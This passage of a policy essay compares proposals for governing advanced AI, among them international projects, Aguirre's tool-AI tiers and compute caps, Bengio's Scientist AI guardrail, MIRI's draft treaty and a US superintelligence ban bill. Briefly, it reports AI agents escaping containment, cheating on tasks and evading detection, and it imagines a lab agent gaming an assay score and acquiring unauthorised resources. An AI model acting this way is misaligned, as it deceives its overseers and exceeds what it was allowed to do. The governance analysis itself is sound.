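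Even the stricter rule covers little of how the AI would be used. The list of major decisions includes deploying a model but not choosing its tasks afterwards. Once the members had agreed to deploy a model, the United States could presumably decide alone whether to use it for vaccines or military logistics, unless the terms of deployment or the model's built-in constraints ruled one of them out. This follows from the design's core idea, which is to give other countries influence over a few decisions and leave the daily ones to the United States. The treaty defines "beneficial" AI as AI that helps people reason, cooperate and live longer and is "broadly beneficial to society", which is so broad that the makers of most commercial products could claim to meet it.

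### The atomic plan of 1946

Governments have considered a scheme like this before, for atomic energy. In 1946, the US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would carry out all dangerous work itself and license safe work to countries and companies.

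The advisers called an activity dangerous if it helped to obtain the raw materials for a bomb, produce enough plutonium or uranium-235, or make these into a weapon. They therefore classed uranium mining as dangerous, even though a mine alone can't produce a bomb. They classed radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors as safe. Power stations could be safe, with some supervision, if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which is useless for weapons until somebody removes an added substance in a complex plant. The advisers estimated that a country diverting fuel from such a power station would need two or three years to make a few bombs.

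The advisers judged a plant by what it could do, whatever its operators intended. That test is easier to apply than a limit on how AI is used, because the same model may design a vaccine or the virus it protects against. Nothing in AI corresponds closely to denatured fuel. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who steals the weights may be able to undo that training far more quickly than a country could build a plant to purify uranium. The advisers may have been too hopeful even about uranium. They warned that new methods might make denatured material usable in bombs, and scientists later published an explanation because the public had misunderstood how much safety denaturing could give.

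*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also argues that the authority should control only what safety requires and leave the rest of the field to countries and companies. A total monopoly would be "hard to live under" and might lose the scheme its support. Even so, the authority would own roughly half of any large atomic power industry, because the safe power stations would depend on fuel from dangerous ones, which would generate about as much electricity.

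The 1946 report is more detailed than the MAGIC paper on who draws the line between safe and dangerous work, but its answer is also incomplete. A charter would settle the clear cases. For the others, the advisers left open which decisions needed the approval of individual nations, which could go to a UN body such as the Security Council, and which the authority could make itself. They expected the line to move as knowledge advanced, and thought that an agency without the expertise to redraw it would not deserve confidence.

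President Truman's administration adopted the plan in 1946, although Secretary of State James Byrnes and others distrusted the Soviet Union and, according to Milestone Documents' *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, thought it foolish to give up a military advantage. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and then agree on controls, and it refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

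The dispute over timing would be hard to avoid in any such scheme, because the leading country wants controls in place before it gives up its lead, and the others want it to give up its lead first. Better drafting might not have helped, since the Soviet government was already building a bomb and may never have intended to stop. MacAskill's plan would address the dispute by letting the United States keep most of its lead. He also prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by the UN, partly because the Security Council could deadlock. He accepts that such a coalition is less likely to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

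### Power, theft and a single failure

The most serious objection to these plans is that they concentrate power. An organisation with the world's only AGI could become stronger than any government, with no rival system to check it. Forethought considers this a disadvantage relative to regulated private companies, but sees an international project as safer than one run by the United States alone. MacAskill argues that each member of a coalition will demand protection against the others, and that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators. Both arguments are weaker if one government has a majority of the votes, because its leader's intentions then matter far more than those of the average leader.

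His plan also has physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. "If technically feasible", the model's weights would exist only in encrypted parts that two-thirds of the founders must agree to unlock. The members would have to unlock the weights to run the model, so dividing them protects a stored copy better than one in use. A country that seized a data centre on its own soil might also disable the switch. The safeguards would make a takeover slower and easier to notice, but they would probably not stop a determined host government.

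The advisers of 1946 faced the same problem with atomic plants. They doubted that UN guards could do more than make a token stand against the host country, so they wanted plants and stockpiles spread across several nations. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would still have their own. The seizure would also give them an unmistakable warning, a year or more before the country had enough bombs to affect a war. A stolen or seized AGI would allow no such delay, because whoever took it could run it as soon as suitable computers were available. The theft might also go unnoticed, since copying a model leaves the original in place. If complete copies of the model were spread across countries, the others would still have theirs after one country seized its own, but each additional site would also give thieves another place to steal the model.

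Proponents would use secrecy and planning to deal with the risk of theft. MAGIC's isolation from the internet would make theft harder. Forethought expects governments to protect a model better than private companies do, but concedes that security could become harder as more countries participate. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project prepare detailed plans for theft of the weights and for an attempt by insiders to seize power. These plans might limit the damage, but they couldn't get a stolen copy back.

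A single project might also make a mistake that nobody outside it could notice. A hidden flaw in its model would affect every copy. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that several research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction, which would sacrifice some security and control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that a team separate from the project's risk managers estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. This is sensible, but the estimate would be as uncertain as any other value of p for AGI. However, a monopoly could stop when its staff found something alarming, without the risk of a competitor overtaking it. MacAskill thinks that pauses of only a few months could be very valuable.

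Critics might also expect a project built for emergencies to slide into routine use. MAGIC and the Intelsat plan both intend routine use eventually, so the worry there is that it would come too early. The financial incentives in MacAskill's plan make this more likely. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and he expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Members would earn profits in proportion to their investment and would also vote on when to deploy. MacAskill admits that the spending would bring AGI sooner, and accepts this in exchange for more control over its development. That exchange is a bad one for anyone whose main aim is to keep the number of uses small.

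### Whether governments would agree

The MAGIC paper doesn't address political feasibility, except to suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national moratoriums and later combine them in a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a joint project as the last of four institutions that governments would build in stages. National regulation would come first, followed by an international agency and an agreement on chips, and then a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would carry out frontier training runs.

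The United Nations offers a forum for such talks but has little power to enforce their results. The Stack reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told some 4,000 delegates at a UN conference on AI that "every country has a seat at the table" for the first time. A panel of 40 experts wrote a report for the meeting but made no policy recommendations. Any rules from this process would bind only the states that ratified them. A seat in the forum also doesn't give a country a vote on how to use an AGI, and under the Intelsat plan most countries would get such a vote only if they bought equity.

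MacAskill thinks the United States might accept limits on its control in return for money, talent and a secure supply of chips. Other countries could also put pressure on it, for example by withholding the machines that chipmakers need. He thinks agreement is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself extremely fast. But he thinks they are more likely to see AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet, in which case sharing the cost would be a more important reason to join.

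## Specialised tools in place of general autonomous systems

MAGIC and the Intelsat plan would each build a general system and decide later what to use it for. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025; earlier version 2023) argues that people can get nearly everything they want from AI without building one. Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He wants governments to close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence, and companies to build powerful tools instead. Under his rules, a regulator would mostly examine what kind of system a developer has built, and would rarely have to judge whether its purpose, such as finding a cure or making an advertisement, justifies running it.

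### Two properties out of three

Aguirre reads the letters A-G-I as autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system can carry out long tasks with little human oversight. A general one works across many fields, including ones its developers never trained it for, and an intelligent one matches human experts at what it does best. He counts a system as "full" AGI only if it equals top experts at essentially every cognitive task.

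Many existing systems have one of these properties. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, is highly intelligent in his sense but only predicts the shapes of proteins. A self-driving car is autonomous. He classes GPT-4 as general but neither expert nor autonomous.

Aguirre would permit any two of the three properties together, because the missing one leaves people a way to stay in charge. A car that drives better than any human can still do nothing but drive. A brilliant system that only answers questions leaves every action to somebody else. If a general assistant acts by itself but is less able than an expert, people can probably catch its mistakes. A system with all three could replace people wholesale and compete with them for control. Aguirre doesn't call the permitted systems safe, and compares a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

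His licensing scheme is based on the same count. In the table below, a safety case is a documented argument that a system's risk stays under a set limit.

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
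| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a bounded risk, plus a kill switch nobody can remove and other safeguards |
| Any model above the compute caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

So the scheme doesn't completely ban systems that combine all three. A developer who could prove such a system controllable might get a licence, although nobody can prove this today. Purpose also matters in one case, because Aguirre thinks an expert virology system probably belongs in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

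### The caps and the liability rules

Aguirre would cap all the computation that goes into a model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the computation for running the model at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. MacAskill's treaty also uses 10²⁷ FLOP, but would let members exceed it with approval, whereas Aguirre would forbid larger runs until countries agreed to lift the cap.

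The speed cap, the more unusual of the two, is far above the 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second that Aguirre estimates a model like GPT-4 needs to produce text as fast as a person thinks. Models that reason at length use far more. He estimates that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on puzzles that a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds, so matching that person's speed would take about 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At that efficiency, the cap would hold such a model to roughly human speed on hard problems.

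Like MAGIC's threshold, the caps would weaken as efficiency improved. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, then five years later a developer could match a 10²⁷ FLOP model with about a hundredth of the computation. He admits that a fixed cap would then not be useful for long, and he would let an international agency lower it.

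Enforcement would rely on hardware. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, and they could build in security features like those that lock a stolen phone. A chip might run only while it kept receiving permission from a regulator, or connect only to chips on an approved list. The United States would first ask companies to stop runs above the cap, then negotiate an agreement with China and any other country that can make advanced AI chips. It could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow.

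Liability could come sooner, because it needs no new agency. In the United States, someone harmed by a product often has to show that a particular company was at fault. Aguirre would make the developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so they would pay for harm without proof of fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim from any company involved, and the companies would divide the bill among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

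A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably controllable, or that it uses at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow. Aguirre hopes this would lead companies to choose not to build full AGI. The threat of stricter liability would probably influence a firm that worries about lawsuits, but nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the company or the courts. He accepts that liability is the wrong tool for risks on that scale, so he also proposes injunctions and licensing.

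### Drexler's distilled specialists

Aguirre's limits are legal ones. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had earlier looked for a way to limit what a system knows. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, starts from a bad situation: developers have AI that can write better AI than itself, nobody understands how it works inside, and commercial pressure ensures that somebody will use it. He proposes to give it an unusual job. His notation for one round of improvement is roughly

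Improve(base AI, object AI, metric) → new AI

where the base AI rewrites the object AI to score better on the metric. If the metric is performance, the result is a smarter system each time. Drexler would choose minimum description length (the MDL of his title), so that the AI looks for the most compact program that can still learn.

Drexler expects compression to strip out knowledge, because knowledge takes up a lot of space and teachers can supply it later. What remains would resemble an extremely gifted infant. It would know no Chinese until someone gave it a dictionary, since nobody can work out a Chinese dictionary from first principles. Detailed plans for acting in the outside world also depend on facts that can't be worked out that way, so he expects compression to remove those plans too.

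Developers would then teach separate copies separate subjects. One copy might learn about structures, heat and airflow to design aircraft, but nothing about language or politics. After each job they could restore it to its original state, so that it would not gradually learn about the world from its tasks. For larger projects they would combine specialists. In his engineering example, one component discusses requirements with the user, others generate designs and test them in simulation, and another stores the successful ones for reuse.

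The scheme requires somebody to build and run the self-improving system before there is anything to distil. Drexler assumes that self-improvement will arrive before dangerous agency, or that developers can return to a saved version from which it will. If he is wrong, distillation would expose people to the system the scheme was meant to avoid. Aguirre's accounting rules would also be an obstacle, because they count the larger model's computation towards the distilled model's total. A specialist model distilled from one that exceeded the cap would therefore be illegal, however small it was.

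The report is a design study with no experiments. Its separation of learning from knowledge also fits today's language models poorly, because they get much of their skill from the same text that gives them knowledge of people and politics. (Developers now use "distillation" to mean training a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is a different technique.) Drexler warns that safe components can add up to a dangerous system. He also points out that designing a circuit and planning a strategy lie on one continuum of reasoning about means and ends, so a system specialised for one may be closer to doing the other than its intended use suggests.

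### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would keep AI general but remove its autonomy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. They want to use it to speed up research, check other AI systems' actions in advance, and eventually help people build superintelligence more safely.

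Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, work out the central component. They would first convert most of its training text into records of who said what. "A doctor wrote in 2019 that the drug works" would go in as an observation, while "the drug works" would remain a hypothesis with an unknown truth value. This should let the system learn from human writing without taking on the aims and biases of the people who wrote it. Given a context x and its data D, the predictor Q estimates how likely a statement y is to be true:

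Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Training rewards the predictor for explaining the data, not for what happens after somebody acts on its answers. This is the main difference from a chatbot, which developers reward for answers people like, so it may learn to flatter its users.

A guardrail then decides whether to release each answer. It compares the predicted chance of harm if the system answers, p₁, with the chance if it stays silent, p₀, and withholds the answer when

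ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where the operators set α. Suppose that they choose α = ln 3, about 1.1, which blocks any answer that more than triples the odds of harm. If the chance of harm without an answer is 0.1%, the guardrail tolerates a rise to about 0.3%. If the chance is already 10%, it tolerates a rise to 25%. The same setting is therefore much more permissive in absolute terms during an emergency, when people would most want to use the system. That may be the right policy for an outbreak, but someone ought to choose it deliberately.

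The safety proof relies on the idea that a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm consistently across many different questions. It assumes that such patterns are extremely rare among the predictors that training could start from, and that nothing in the training pushes towards them. If both assumptions hold, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also measures safety against what the data imply, so a predictor could count as safe and still miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. The paper specifies what the conversion of text must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, which is a large gap because the argument depends on the conversion.

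LawZero, the non-profit Bengio launched in June 2025 to build the system, is well funded but has produced few results so far. Its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions but reports no findings. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, Canada and Germany have given it C$300 million, part of which will pay for computing infrastructure in Canada. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system.

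The funding may not be enough. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and that it will need training on the scale of current frontier models. A Scientist AI capable enough to serve as a guardrail would be one of the most capable general systems in the world, and would pass Aguirre's test only because it lacks autonomy.

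### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, adopted some of the same ideas for a commercial laboratory. In a November 2025 essay, he described a "humanist superintelligence" that would work on particular problems within set limits, rather than an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. He planned to apply it first to medicine.

In June 2025 Microsoft reported that a diagnostic system had solved up to about 85% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues, books or search tools, so the comparison favours the system. It coordinated general language models rather than being a specialised model itself, and it did best with OpenAI's o3. Microsoft used these models for diagnosis, but they could have done many other jobs.

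That makes Suleyman's limit more a limit on use than on design, and the company that profits from the system would enforce it. His essay includes no numerical caps like Aguirre's. But it shows that a large developer sees a market for confined systems, which affects whether anyone will build them.

### One drug-discovery task, done three ways

Suppose a laboratory wants an antibiotic against a bacterium that resists existing ones. It could train a narrow model on molecules that chemists have already tested, and have it rank ten million others by how likely they are to stop the bacterium from growing. Chemists would then make and test the best hundred. Most mistakes would lead only to a failed test, and the model couldn't order chemicals or contact anybody. But it would miss anything outside its data, such as the failure of a similar drug in patients. Such a model could also be misused, since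 anyone with one that screens out toxic molecules can reverse the ranking to look for poisons.

A general model could read the literature, suggest a part of the bacterium that nobody had thought of attacking, write the software to run the narrow model and draft the experiments, with a scientist approving each step. The laboratory would gain ideas from other fields, but anyone with the login could also use the model's knowledge of pathogens. Supervision is also likely to weaken as the model succeeds. A scientist who has approved 200 good suggestions will probably read the next one less carefully, and may be unable to judge it if the model has become the better biologist.

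The third option is an autonomous agent that controls a robotic laboratory. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes systems that generate hypotheses, run the experiments, process the results and begin again, though it says that only early signs of this are visible. Such an agent could work through the night without waiting for approval, but it could also spend that time pursuing the wrong thing. If the test for dead bacteria is a colour change, a molecule that only changes the colour scores as well as one that kills the bacteria, and an agent that optimises the score may produce hundreds of these false positives.

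An agent with a budget and a network connection could do worse than spoil an experiment. It could acquire computing power or materials that nobody had authorised. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents in the incidents of 2026 escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection. None of those agents was designing drugs, but the incentive to cheat on a score doesn't depend on the subject.

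The laboratory's gain from full autonomy depends on how long the other stages of drug development take. In an invented example, finding a candidate drug takes four years without AI, and trials in people take another seven. The narrow model might cut the search to three years, the supervised model to two and the agent to one, for totals of ten, nine and eight years. Moving from supervision to autonomy then saves one year out of nine but adds most of the new danger. The saving would be much larger if AI could replace most of the trials, but regulators would first have to trust its predictions of how drugs affect people.

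### Whether most benefits need general systems

Aguirre would keep general systems as well as narrow ones, provided that the general systems are passive or no better than people. He says that humanity would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping there. This claim is more modest than the phrase "tools instead of AGI" suggests, because it doesn't assume that narrow models are enough.

Biology provides the best evidence for narrow tools. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that a protein model with 111 million parameters beat the previous leading methods on ProteinGym, a standard test, and that a genomics model with 200 million parameters outperformed one with 40 billion. These are real advantages in prediction, but developing a medicine takes much more than a good benchmark score.

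Small models tend to excel in fields with large, tidy datasets and a clear measure of success, but other problems have neither. Aguirre himself mentions self-driving cars, which seemed to need only narrow skills but turned out to need extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable. The blogger amorehead reports in *A bittersweet lesson in the learning* that Anthropic's general model Fable took a clear lead on a test of discovering new physical laws. One leaderboard is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect, because a specialised model can't be trained on examples of a law that nobody has discovered yet.

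Mathematics is a harder case for Aguirre. The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a general model working with a mathematician at Anthropic. One could count the model as a tool in expert hands, since a person took part. But Anthropic sells the same family of models to run as agents, so whether a model has two of the three properties or all three can depend on how the customer uses it.

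The answer also depends on which benefits one counts. Aguirre says that companies pursue AGI largely to capture part of the roughly $100 trillion the world produces each year, by automating human labour. He regards this automation as a threat, but someone who sees it as the main benefit would lose a great deal under his plan. For science and medicine, his claim seems plausible where researchers already know what to measure. It is much less certain where the hard part is finding the right question. No study has yet compared the three approaches on the same disease from start to finish.

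### The cost of delay

Roughly 60 million people die each year. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, a policy that delays those cures would lead to preventable deaths. People who make this argument add that deaths from disease are certain, whereas an AI catastrophe is speculative. They see caution about AI as dangerous too, especially for people who are already ill.

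Aguirre concedes part of this. He writes that "immortality and the cure to all diseases" will take longer without AGI, which he considers a real drawback. But he argues that cures are of little use if AI brings on a global war or the collapse of society, and that researchers with good tools should get a chance at the problem first. He also favours waiting because society can still build AGI later, with almost everyone there to benefit, while nobody can undo a disaster.

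"Almost everyone" is roughly true of a short delay. Over ten years, about 600 million people would die, or roughly one in 13 of those now alive. The phrase would be untrue of a fifty-year delay, so the strength of his reply depends on how long the gates stay closed, and he gives no date.

A rough calculation shows where the two sides part. Let D be the number of deaths a year that autonomous general systems would prevent and tools would not, T the delay in years, W the number of people alive, and r the amount by which waiting lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Waiting saves more lives if

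r × W > D × T

With eight billion people, a ten-year delay and D at 5 million, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, or about 3.8 points if D is 30 million. Someone who thinks a decade of research would halve the risk should wait in both cases if they put the risk of rushing at 10%, but in neither if they put it at 1%.

The inequality leaves out future generations, who would strengthen the case for waiting, and it counts every death equally, although a catastrophe would also kill the young. It also assumes that researchers would make good use of the delay. If they learn little, or if another country builds the system anyway, r could be close to zero and the deaths during the delay would bring no benefit. D is just as uncertain. Estimates of what superintelligence might cure often use a world with no new medicine as the baseline, when a fair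 baseline would include much better tools.

### Whether a tool stays a tool

A language model by itself only produces text. To make it an agent, a programmer writes a short program, called a wrapper, that gives the model a goal, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step, returns the result to the model and repeats the process. Aguirre noted in 2025 that wrappers could already turn language models into agents, and he put a 90% probability on developers reaching human-level agency by combining existing models with known techniques.

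His definitions take this into account. A system counts as autonomous if someone can easily make it perform long tasks, and as passive only if it would remain very limited after modest modification. These rules are sensible, but a frontier model sold as a chatbot would probably count as autonomous under them. There may be few systems of the kind he most wants to keep, which are highly capable and general but passive. He acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote and suggests training models to plan poorly, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do.

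The Scientist AI doesn't escape the problem either. Someone with a goal G could list the possible actions, ask the predictor how likely each one is to bring about G, and carry out the action with the highest

Q(G | action, x)

before asking again. Every answer would be honest and the predictor would still have no goals of its own, yet the whole arrangement would be an agent with whatever goal the user had chosen. Bengio and colleagues state plainly that their guarantees don't rule this out. They want any agency to sit in separate code that people can audit, with the guardrail checking each output. That protects the public while the operator leaves the guardrail in place. A thief with a copy of the model could simply omit it, as could any user if the developer published the weights.

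LawZero says that its current research directions include agentic extensions. These are attractive because a customer who can have the finished work will seldom settle for advice on how to do it. Even a well-designed tool therefore needs limits on access. Aguirre reaches a similar conclusion about models released for anyone to modify and calls for strong restrictions on what developers may publish.

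His cap on running speed works better than the label "passive" because it counts the computation of the whole connected system. A wrapper that calls a model a thousand times a second uses a thousand calls' worth of the allowance, however its owner labels it. But like MAGIC's threshold, the cap applies regardless of what the computation is for.

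## A draft treaty and two bills that ban superintelligence and permit other AI

MIRI's draft treaty also centers on compute caps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, late 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to keep anyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people keep using existing AI. In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London proposed national bans with a similar aim.

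### The limits in the draft agreement

Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so the agreement would need both. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two governments would be the first members of an Executive Council that runs the agreement, and they could later admit other powerful states. Most countries would join the coalition without a seat on the council. Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in changing the rules, so that the council can act quickly.

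The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also MAGIC's limit. Developers would need the coalition's approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the coalition would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would need no permission. These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would prohibit anyone from repeating its training. Scher and colleagues prefer low limits because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limits too high would be far worse than setting them too low.

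Like other compute caps, these would weaken as algorithms improved. The proposal uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold alone. The coalition would therefore also prohibit research into better methods for general AI, along with research that could defeat the agreement's checks. It might later prohibit research into kinds of AI that need far less computation than today's.

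Inspectors would then have to detect banned research as well as banned machines. According to the proposal, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough to make interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower programmes practical. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had broken the research ban. Detecting banned research looks like the least reliable part of the plan, because an improved algorithm can fit in a few pages of code, and the number of skilled people is a poorer guide to how practical monitoring would be now that AI agents do some of the research.

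### What people could still do

People could keep running existing models, and the agreement explicitly exempts safe AI with a particular application, such as self-driving cars. Many scientific models would also be too small to be controlled. AlphaFold, for example, is well below the lower threshold. These rules apply regardless of how important the task is, so a company could use an old model to write advertising copy but could not train a new one above the limit to design a vaccine.

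The permission to run existing models was easier to defend in 2025. Scher and colleagues warn that governments must control the running of models as well as the training once somebody has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or one that can do much of AI research. Their draft concentrates on training because controls on running would be more invasive. Since then, Anthropic has built Mythos, which can carry out cyberattacks, and unreleased models that speed up the company's own research. It is debatable whether any of these is the kind of system Scher and colleagues warn about. But governments that signed the agreement today would have to either let the owners of such models keep running them or add the controls that the draft tries to avoid.

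### How inspectors would check

The coalition would first have to find the specialised chips that frontier training runs use by the thousand. Few companies make these chips, so the coalition could track new ones from the factory. Finding those already sold is harder. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some chips. They also reject the idea that old chips will stop mattering as new ones outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips.

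The coalition would next bring the chips under supervision. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The size of this allowance matters because the time a run takes is

time = computation ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, which is optimistic, 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A secret project with one such cluster would therefore be very slow. But after two more years of progress in algorithms, the same cluster could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in less than three months, so the limit on hardware depends on the research ban to prevent that progress.

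Inspectors would then have to tell whether a chip is running an existing model or training a new one. Network traffic might help them, because a large training run makes thousands of chips exchange data continuously, while ordinary use consists of many smaller, separate jobs. But some training looks much like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a developer runs a model on many problems and adjusts it towards the attempts that succeeded, so much of the computation goes into running the model. Scher and colleagues hope for tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that would report what kind of work the chips are doing. Until those exist, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the machines.

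Governments already have some of what this requires, such as intelligence agencies, export controls and experience of nuclear inspections, and the concentrated supply chain makes new chips easier to count. But they have no agreement that lets foreign inspectors into each other's data centres, and as of late 2025 the technology for checking a chip's work remotely was at an early stage. Even with better technology, the owner of a hidden chip could refuse to install the update. Finding the chips therefore seems to depend mainly on effort and political will, while telling permitted from forbidden work at scale still needs research.

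If these checks exposed a violation, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use "other means" to disrupt the project. The draft's main text does not specify these means, but they presumably include sabotage or force. The coalition might have little time to act, because a country that openly left the agreement would still have its data centres. Scher and colleagues note that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this to preserve the use of existing models, so the ordinary uses that the agreement allows also make it easier to break.

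### The Sanders–Casar bill

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They unveiled the bill on 23 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), though it did not yet have a number. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* says they introduced it on 3 September, but that day they only announced "forthcoming legislation", in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public. Their later press release, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, announces the introduction.

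The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sponsors define advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president or Congress that disliked AI or the new department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

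After the pause, developers of advanced AI would need a federal charter. They would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, they would also have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities. Casar says the bill also bans "AI building AI", which would go much further than Anthropic's 14-day wait.

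Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies that did would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk, means they must dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders says he modelled the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

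The thresholds in the proposals so far differ by a factor of up to 100,000:

| Training computation | Proposal | Rule above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI's draft agreement | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's draft agreement | Prohibited |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MAGIC | Prohibited outside the joint laboratory |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Sanders–Casar bill | Paused, then allowed with a federal charter and approval |
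| 10²⁵ FLOP | Aguirre | Compulsory reporting |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre | Prohibited |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | MacAskill's draft treaty | Approval by the international project |

The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only to decide which general-purpose models carry extra duties to test for risks and report serious incidents. A threshold that is tolerable for assigning those duties can have serious drawbacks when used to halt models, because it also halts any harmless model above it.

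The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Some employees of the leading AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The sponsors want Democrats to make it a priority if the party regains control of Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

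### Sobel's bill and ControlAI's campaign

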